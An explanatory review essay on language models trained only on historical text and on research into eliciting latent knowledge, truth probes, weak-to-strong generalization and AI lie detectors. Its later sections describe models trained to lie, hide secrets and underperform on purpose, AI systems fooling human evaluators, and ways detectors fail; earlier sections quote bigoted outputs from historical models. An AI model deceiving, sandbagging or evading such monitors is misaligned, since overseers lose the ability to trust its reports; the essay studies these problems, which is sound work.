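If a model's surprise rises on text about later years, it was trained on less text about those years, but the rise doesn't locate the cutoff exactly. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) demonstrated this with a model of classical Chinese meant to be trained only on books composed before 1840. Liu tested the model on year-by-year annals that historians compiled later, and divided its surprise by that of a modern model to allow for passages that are hard for any model to predict.

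This relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, compared with about 1 for modern models. But the rise started before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the training text for that dynasty end in 1820. Liu then trained three smaller models on text with different end dates. Adding later court records to the text up to 1840 lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. Relative surprise therefore varies with how well the training text covers a given year.

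The tests on the model also missed contamination that Liu already knew about. A search of the corpus had found at least four books apparently composed after 1840 and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) tested Polish models trained on text up to 1918 on single words. For the largest model, words from after 1918 took about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode than words of the period, a gap that modern Polish models did not show. This is good evidence that the model learned the vocabulary of its period, but the same test would not detect a later book that avoids new words.

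### Dates as labels

Every cutoff depends on the date label attached to each document. Temporal leakage occurs when later material enters the training data through wrong dates or modern additions. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to journals and other series that libraries date by their first year. TypewriterLM could produce the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because of a late volume in a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. These label errors are systematic because every later volume of such a series gets the same wrong date, so collecting more series makes the problem worse.

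Liu's first attempt went wrong in a similar way. It assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and so placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting model was supposed to be trained only on text up to 1840, but when given the names of the emperors' reigns up to that year, it continued with the next one.

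A filter that deletes every document mentioning a date after the cutoff would also remove some old text. Kocur found an encyclopedia in which scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989, and a genuine 1908 document about a loan due by 1968.

Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a program that searched for anachronistic phrases, but some later material got through. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. The developers report that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly had information about Roosevelt's presidency, and that the 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

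A leaked fact is easy to recognise because it comes with a name or a date. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may also have absorbed social values from after 1913, which are difficult to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them. For example, a 1950s editor's introduction to a Victorian novel might teach a model a later attitude to marriage without mentioning any later event.

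### A modern judge for a model from 1930

To turn talkie into a chatbot, its developers needed examples of good answers and a way to score new ones. Ready-made material of this kind is modern, so they built their own in three stages:

1. They made question-and-answer pairs from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and trained talkie on them.
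2. They generated new prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, and had talkie answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, judged the answers. A method called direct preference optimisation then made the preferred answers more probable and the others less so.
3. They trained talkie again on selected conversations between it and another 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

During the second stage, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The test prompts were new, but the same judge had supplied the reward. The rise therefore shows that talkie learned to write answers that Claude rates highly, but an educated reader in 1930 might not have found them better.

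After this process, the smaller version of talkie wrote in "listicles", the list-style articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues say that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. They noticed this habit because it was visible on the page, but a change in opinions would be much harder to see.

The mathematics of this kind of training shows how such a change could happen. In theory, the method multiplies the odds between two possible answers by

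e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the difference in reward between them and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose that a model trained on old text would give a dated opinion 90% of the time and a more modern one 10% of the time, so that the odds are 9 to 1. If the judge slightly prefers the modern answer, and Δ/β is 2.2, the odds move by a factor of 9 and the two answers become equally likely. Someone who then asked for the model's opinion would get a mixture of the old text and the judge's taste, with no way to tell how much each contributed.

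The developers asked Claude to rate how well talkie followed instructions, and nobody has shown that Claude's ratings also depended on the opinions talkie expressed. Researchers could test this by having talkie complete the same unfinished sentences about moral questions before and after the second stage.

The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, observes in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the untuned model knows the 1920s well. The chatbot sounds more late Victorian because its training in conversation drew on old manuals, such as an etiquette guide from 1859. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use models trained on old text as the judges. Those judges would share the period's assumptions, as this purpose requires.

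### Answers made only of old words

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's answers altogether. They began with a passage p from before 1913 and built an answer y from it. A program accepted the answer only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A,

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Numbers also had to appear in the passage. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each of 1,000 answers, and people checked the results. From these examples, the researchers trained a version of their own pre-1913 model to write questions, and so produced 287,860 more pairs.

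The rule keeps out later words and most later facts. It is less effective at keeping out later opinions, because leaving out one word can reverse a sentence. If a passage said "Woman is not by nature fitted for the vote", the program would also accept "Woman is by nature fitted for the vote". A modern AI judge also chose which answers were good enough to keep, so present-day taste could have influenced the selection.

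The loss in quality was moderate. TypewriterLM's answers won 46.5% of the time when GPT-4o mini compared them with those of GPT-1900, which had learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely. TypewriterLM was much worse than talkie at following precise instructions when tuned on about 1,000 examples, but came close when tuned on the larger set.

### What the models say where beliefs have changed

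Critics and testers have published some of talkie's answers on race and women. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, by Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, quotes it as answering "I would not let a black professor teach my child" and as calling women intellectually inferior to men. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. These examples show that the models can produce such views, but not how often they do or how common the views were at the time.

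An answer from talkie doesn't necessarily reflect 1930 either. Breen asked 100 copies of the model what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor, while another named Herbert Hoover as president. The model's answer about the distant future described Heaven and the end of earthly things. Res Obscura recommends treating talkie as an index of ideas from the whole 19th and early 20th centuries, so an opinion that sounds like 1930 may come from a book published in 1850.

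*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic test, using twelve moral questions adapted from American opinion surveys. In 1936, for example, pollsters asked whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. The researchers turned this into a sentence for the model to complete with a verdict and a reason. They sampled each model repeatedly and selected one coherent answer per question, usually one that matched the model's most frequent verdict.

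They then had 240 people in Britain and the United States predict the answers of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted talkie's answers, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group.

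Yakura and colleagues caution that such an encounter does not establish what people of the period believed. After about twenty minutes with a program, the participants still seem to have drawn conclusions about real people. Their new ratings may even be more accurate, since earlier research suggests that most people overestimate the morals of the past. But twelve chosen questions, with one selected answer to each, are weak grounds for changing a rating. The original surveys would be a better source because they recorded what living people said, and researchers could use them as an independent check on the model. However, they record opinions only from a few years after talkie's cutoff onward.

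### Whose writing survives

Polay and colleagues object to calling talkie "an LM from 1930". Its training text is printed English, and most people who got into print were probably white, male and well off. When Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, nearly all claimed to be men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Handwritten letters, account books and testimony in other languages are missing, and Polay and colleagues point out that most such sources are not machine-readable. Historians have learned over generations to recover other lives from the gaps and margins of official records, but a model trained only on print has no access to what was never printed.

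The developers have not released a list of talkie's sources, so outsiders can't measure the imbalance. Farr says that she raised the problem with two of the developers five months before talkie's release and that they showed only vague interest.

The two sides also disagree about offensive answers. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, the developers left offensive views in the training text because removing them would distort the historical record. They described the usual safety training as putting a thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues reply that the developers had already introduced a bias by choosing only the texts that were easiest to obtain. Their reply is stronger because Claude, a present-day model, had already helped decide during tuning which answers talkie should give.

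Training talkie to avoid bigoted answers would not make it more representative, because its answers would still reflect the views of the same writers, only in more polite language. The public chatbot now hides some answers behind a notice that they may be inappropriate. Polay and colleagues would prefer a notice explaining that the answer is a narrow view of the past, which would help readers understand what is wrong with it.

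### The Chronologic benchmark

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Historians and computer scientists wrote its 866 questions based on 187 texts of the period. Each question includes its context, because people in the same year disagreed. One question is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer comes from a nationalist Indian historian, who wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves. One of the wrong answers comes from a British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Both texts are authentic, and a model that presented the report's view as what people thought would leave out the historian's view.

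One of the benchmark's two scoring methods compares the probability a model assigns to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones. On this measure, the untuned talkie scored highest of the open models tested, with 39.5% correct on questions about missing text and 44.0% on those about knowledge and reasoning. An otherwise identical model trained on the modern web scored 18.2% and 34.1%. Some of this lead may come from familiarity with the source texts, because Underwood and colleagues drew many of them from the same Harvard collection that supplied much of talkie's training data. Their check for memorised books covered four modern models but not talkie.

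In the other, models write their own answers and Claude compares them with the period texts.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and reasoning | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (tuned) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 years |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 years |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 years |

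Here the two newest models easily do best, even at matching the style of a particular decade. GPT-4o did worse than talkie at matching a decade's style and at writing for a given context. That second task is also the hardest for the newest models. The best model scored 71.7 on it, while an authentic answer from the period would score about 90. Underwood and colleagues say that readers can still recognise the results as pastiche. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become exaggeratedly pious.

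A recent model is therefore the better choice for a teacher who wants one convincing imitation of a Victorian letter. A researcher measuring how readily writers of 1910 would have made a certain statement needs realistic probabilities, which talkie comes closer to providing, though Underwood and colleagues consider no model reliable enough yet. The benchmark does not resolve the criticism from Polay and colleagues either, because it too relies on published writing. Its creators acknowledge that this favours the experience of elites, despite their efforts to include books by women, a formerly enslaved man and authors from Asia. A model could therefore score 90 and still misrepresent what ordinary people believed.

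### General relativity from a library of 1911

One ambitious use of these models is to test whether they can get past the errors of their period. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to give an AI system everything known before 1911 and see whether it can produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names Machina Mirabilis, a project by the developer of GPT-1900, as a recent attempt at such a test.

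GPT-1900 is a weak candidate for rediscovering relativity. It scored 23.9% on a set of hard school science questions, most with four options, so it did no better than guessing. Its text also ends before Einstein published his special theory in 1905, so it would have more to work out than a model with a 1911 cutoff. It was also tuned on answers that a modern model wrote freely, so a promising remark about space and time from the tuned version could come from later physics. None of these results shows that a model trained on old text can rediscover relativity.

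The clearest success so far is much smaller. Levine and colleagues gave a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, to models trained on text from before 1931 and asked them to write new programs. All the correct answers were either a single line or a slight change to an example. In the best case, the model received a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and changed a plus sign to a minus to make a program that decodes it. This suggests the model had some grasp of how to reverse an operation, which it could not have learned from Python in its training text.

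Models trained only on old text score low on modern tests partly because of how the questions are worded. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite a test of everyday common sense in the prose of the 1800s, replacing "baking cookies", for example, with "baking biscuits at the hearth". GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and TypewriterLM's from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Tests in modern English may therefore somewhat understate what the older-text models can do, but the gains are far too small to be evidence of hidden expertise in physics.

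The relativity test would have two problems even with a better model. First, a single later textbook that leaked into the training data could supply the answer, and a search for anachronisms may miss it. Second, the person who writes the prompt knows the answer. Einstein's clues included a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit and the fact that a person in free fall feels no weight. Picking those two from everything physicists were discussing in 1911 gives away much of the solution.

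Training also favours the old theory. In the texts available in 1911, physicists treat gravity as a force, and training penalises a model for predicting that they will write anything else. Its most probable answer would therefore be Newton's, even if its internal calculations could support a better one. Developers could reward the model for resolving contradictions instead of imitating its sources, but the people grading its attempts would already know Einstein's theory, and their grades could steer the model towards it.

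## Looking inside a model for knowledge its labels lack

A model trained on the physics of 1911 would predict Newton's answer even if its internal calculations could support Einstein's. More generally, a model trained on flawed labels might represent a fact correctly and still give the wrong answer it was trained to give. Researchers call information that a model represents internally but does not output latent knowledge. If they could extract it, they might be able to correct the labels without a second measurement such as a biopsy. Every attempt so far has needed some correct labels, if only to show that the method worked.

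### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to illustrate the problem. An AI system protects a diamond in the vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose forecast video they like.

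After some actions, the diamond would be stolen but the video would still show it in place, for example because a thief had tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so its calculations must contain information about it. The owners would like to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that information.

They could add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator uses that information to report whether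 the diamond is inside the vault. A "human simulator" instead reports what a person would conclude from the video.

Both reporters give the same answers when people judge the videos correctly, so more data of this kind can't distinguish between them. Where people make mistakes, training on their labels favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues agree that extra sensors are sensible, but they worry that a very capable system could find plans that fool all of them. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails. The human simulator therefore shows that this strategy can fail, but not how often real training would produce a human simulator. In 2021 they expected to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

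### Truth probes trained on labelled statements

Inside a language model, each word becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model recalculates in each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from these numbers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the supervised version:

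1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations for its last word in a late layer. In these models information flows only forwards, so an earlier word's activations cannot reflect the whole statement.
3. Train the probe to output a number near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The model itself doesn't change.
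4. Test the probe on statements about a different subject.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy with this method, using 6,084 statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Statements in the test | Facts about science | Facts about companies |
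|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after extra training on the original statements and on negated statements about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers of the model. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that completely ignored "not" would score about 18% on the negated science facts, because negation reverses the truth of every statement. The actual probes scored between these figures, so they had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences and that "not" only partly reversed.

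Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that more varied training statements would probably fix the trouble with negation. Their deeper objection is that a supervised probe learns to predict the label. To label statements reliably, researchers have to choose settled and unambiguous ones, and most of these are also widely believed, printed in textbooks and easy to verify online. A probe could detect any of those properties instead of truth and still pass the test. If the labels include a popular misconception, a probe that detects wide belief will score higher than one that detects truth. The data included the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann consider not clearly true.

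A probe can also be accurate without revealing what the model takes to be true. One comparison is with a person whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the opinions of the uncle, who keeps buying the wrong stocks.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They reasoned that if a model represents truth, some internal feature should take opposite values for the two, and few other features should behave that way.

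The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model and records their activations. One obvious difference within every pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

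[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, requires one of the probabilities to be close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
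| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and a value above 0.5 counts as a yes. The last two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers, so the method can sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%. They also describe a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, using statements joined by "and".

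"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels, on six models and ten sets of questions, from film reviews to common sense. The averages exclude one model because it had already trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of what the activations contained. T5 gained 12.7 points, which accounted for most of the average improvement. The other four ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 5.7.

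In another experiment, closer to the method's purpose, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before each new one to see whether the model would continue with wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model scored 83.8%. For this model at least, the probe recovered correct answers that the outputs no longer gave.

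### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

The argument for CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss with any yes-or-no feature of the question.

Take an arbitrary feature h, such as h = 1 if the question has an even number of letters and h = 0 if it has an odd number. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is

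[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

The confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is therefore as low as possible, and the probe's answer to every question is h. The probe would answer yes to "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and yes to "Are cats birds?", which has 12.

A second theorem covers real probes, whose loss never reaches exactly zero. It shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives the same answers as any other classifier, without changing the probe's loss. Wherever the probe and the classifier disagree, the conversion replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, but the consistency loss squares that quantity, so that loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same, after a small correction that makes it treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

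The theorems don't determine which probe training will find. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, and such a probe may be unable to count letters. So Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert everyone agrees with, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews themselves. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant,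 so the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce the same effect.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word given as Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. A third experiment makes that explanation less likely, because its prompt never stated an opinion on the question. It described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in the random numbers that training started from.

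This is a version of the human simulator. A character's opinions are also consistent under negation, so adding more rules of logic to the loss may not exclude them. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, which people could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

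The consistency requirement may also have contributed little to the original results. CCS and a standard technique that simply finds the largest difference among the activations gave similar answers, and they agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up to CCS, points out that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

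CCS failed in an even simpler way when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to plain statements and their negations. The loss was as low as 0.003, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of at least 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average of at most 0.04. It had learned to detect the negation, even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation to hide it.

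### When a representation counts as a belief

Both kinds of probe failed because their tests accepted too much. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
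- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its output.

The last condition excludes the forecasts made by reversing the uncle's advice, because the uncle doesn't act on them. Researchers can test this condition more directly in a language model than in a person, by changing the model's activations and seeing whether its output changes.

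Some critics hold that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans keep track of many truths. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any existing model meets their conditions for belief.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) takes a simpler approach and treats a model as having a belief if its answers to related questions agree. Larger models pass this check more often. The measure is practical, but a model that has thoroughly learned a mistake from its labels would also answer consistently.

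The four conditions are hard to apply together where they would matter most. To test accuracy, researchers need questions with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude many scientific and economic disputes on which people would most like to know what a model represents. A probe that met all four conditions on settled questions would be better evidence than one that met only the first, but it could still be tracking what experts say.

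### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Probes leave the model unchanged. Another approach is to train a capable model on flawed labels and find out whether it can do better than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

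PGR = (student − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In a test on photographs, AlexNet, an old image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. A newer model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. AlexNet's labels therefore gave the newer model 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points it could have gained over AlexNet, a PGR of about 0.42.

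The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

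The students nearly always beat their supervisors, presumably because they had already learned a lot about these tasks from text and the weak labels only had to indicate which task to perform. The result for chatbot preferences is the least encouraging, since reward models learn from this kind of data.

The researchers improved results on the language questions by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

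How much a student recovers also depends on which labels are wrong. In one experiment, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. The student did much better than these labels because their mistakes had no pattern for it to learn. In another, the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. The student hardly improved on these labels, although they were no less accurate. These results confirm in real models what the example of a thousand cases suggested about random errors and faulty conventions.

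In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by including the weak model's answer in every question and asking for the student's own. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. Rewarding a model for confidence in its own answers therefore helps little when it can easily predict its supervisor's answers.

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they may find people's mistakes much easier to predict than a small model's. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic. Larger students in their experiments copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging, but the supervisors were small models, not people. Burns and colleagues also warn that the students had probably seen similar questions answered correctly in their training text, which would not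 be the case for problems that no human has solved. The photograph test avoids this second difficulty because the newer model had never trained on labels.

Training a large model on weak labels, despite their errors, made the right answers easier to read from its activations. On a group of the language tasks, probes trained with correct labels were right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after it had been trained on the weak labels. A model trained entirely on correct labels reached 82%. The researchers still needed correct labels to train the probes.

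Later work has kept the basic procedure, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it in the same three training steps. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on what a student can achieve, which depend mainly on the weak model's quality and the training objective. The paper also advises against training for too long, because the student then starts to fit the supervisor's errors. This had happened in the OpenAI experiments, where students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, even before they had seen all the training data once.

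### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer models represent far more than those in the early experiments, which are now several generations old, but methods that search for truth without labels are still not reliable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data make these methods look better than they are. In those data, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false cases are about equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. The team built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages. None of the methods they tried did reliably well, including those that train on easy questions and are meant to generalise to hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly.

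Much recent work instead looks for lies, meaning statements that contradict what the model itself represents as true. This addresses only part of the problem with labels. As *Truthful AI* (2021) pointed out, a lie detector would miss falsehoods that the model represents as true. If a model has completely absorbed the labels' mistakes, it holds no correct answers for the detector to find.

Training models to err gives researchers known cases on which to test detectors of latent knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of such models. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple probes could recover correct answers from the models' activations even when their outputs were wrong. This is direct evidence that latent knowledge can survive training on bad labels. Instead of a probe, split personality training uses a second persona,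 trained into the model to report on its internal state.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on a much larger scale. They first prompted 31 models to lie on questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as knowledge of the user's gender or deliberate underperformance in mathematics. These models discussed the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers.

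| Detector | Median balanced accuracy on models trained to lie |
|---|---|
| AI judge that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |
| New probe, trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Earlier probe from Apollo Research | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers only prompted the underlying models to lie, the last three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. The judge's advantage comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models held the secret. That advantage would disappear with a model that doesn't write down its reasoning.

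The Apollo probe had performed very well on an easier test, role-played deception. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B and measured an AUC of 0.963 on that test. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught about 87% of deceptive ones. A developer who saw only these results would have greatly overestimated the probe.

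Other studies question what such a detector measures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with spurious correlations and with failures during role-play, which had already come up in the experiments with Alice. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that detects only falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

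A probe that predicts a model's mistakes may mainly detect that a question is hard for models in general, rather than anything the model knows about itself. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared two ways of predicting which questions a model would get wrong. A probe on the model's own activations had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.72, while the average failure rate of five other models on the same question had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. The probe is still useful in practice because it needs only one model, and it did better than asking that model to state its confidence as a number, which was barely more informative than chance. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its full title.

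*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use the human simulator. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight behind each example was, from poor to excellent. Once the model is in use, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The idea is appealing because the model no longer has to ignore its evaluators. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from imperfect ones, and people would find it hardest to check the answers that went furthest beyond their own judgment.

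### Scoring a probe without the answers

Researchers use labels to judge probes, even probes trained without them. CCS needed labels in its main evaluation to determine which group of answers meant "yes". Choosing a prompt also depends on labels. When Farquhar and colleagues told Chinchilla to interpret questions literally and ignore common myths, the probes became more accurate on a test of popular misconceptions. Without the correct answers, the researchers would have had no principled reason to prefer that prompt.

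Suppose one probe tracks the truth and another tracks what labellers would say. If the labellers supply the test labels, the second probe scores higher, because the first is marked wrong wherever the labellers are mistaken. If researchers remove the disputed statements to get a cleaner test, both probes score 100%, so the scores don't show which one tracks the truth.

One solution is for researchers to choose the hidden answer themselves, as they do when they train a model to lie. They then have to show that the model represents the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say that the sky is green may represent the sky as green, or may produce the sentence by rote. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models, including those from *AuditBench*, and found only limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them. Before any such training, Llama 3.3 70B, on which many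 of these models were based, falsely reported hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions.

Proving that a model secretly holds a belief is a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed, and these are probably easier to detect than other lies. Models whose developers trained them to censor certain subjects are a more natural test, because nobody built them for the experiment, but researchers still need separate evidence of what each model knows.

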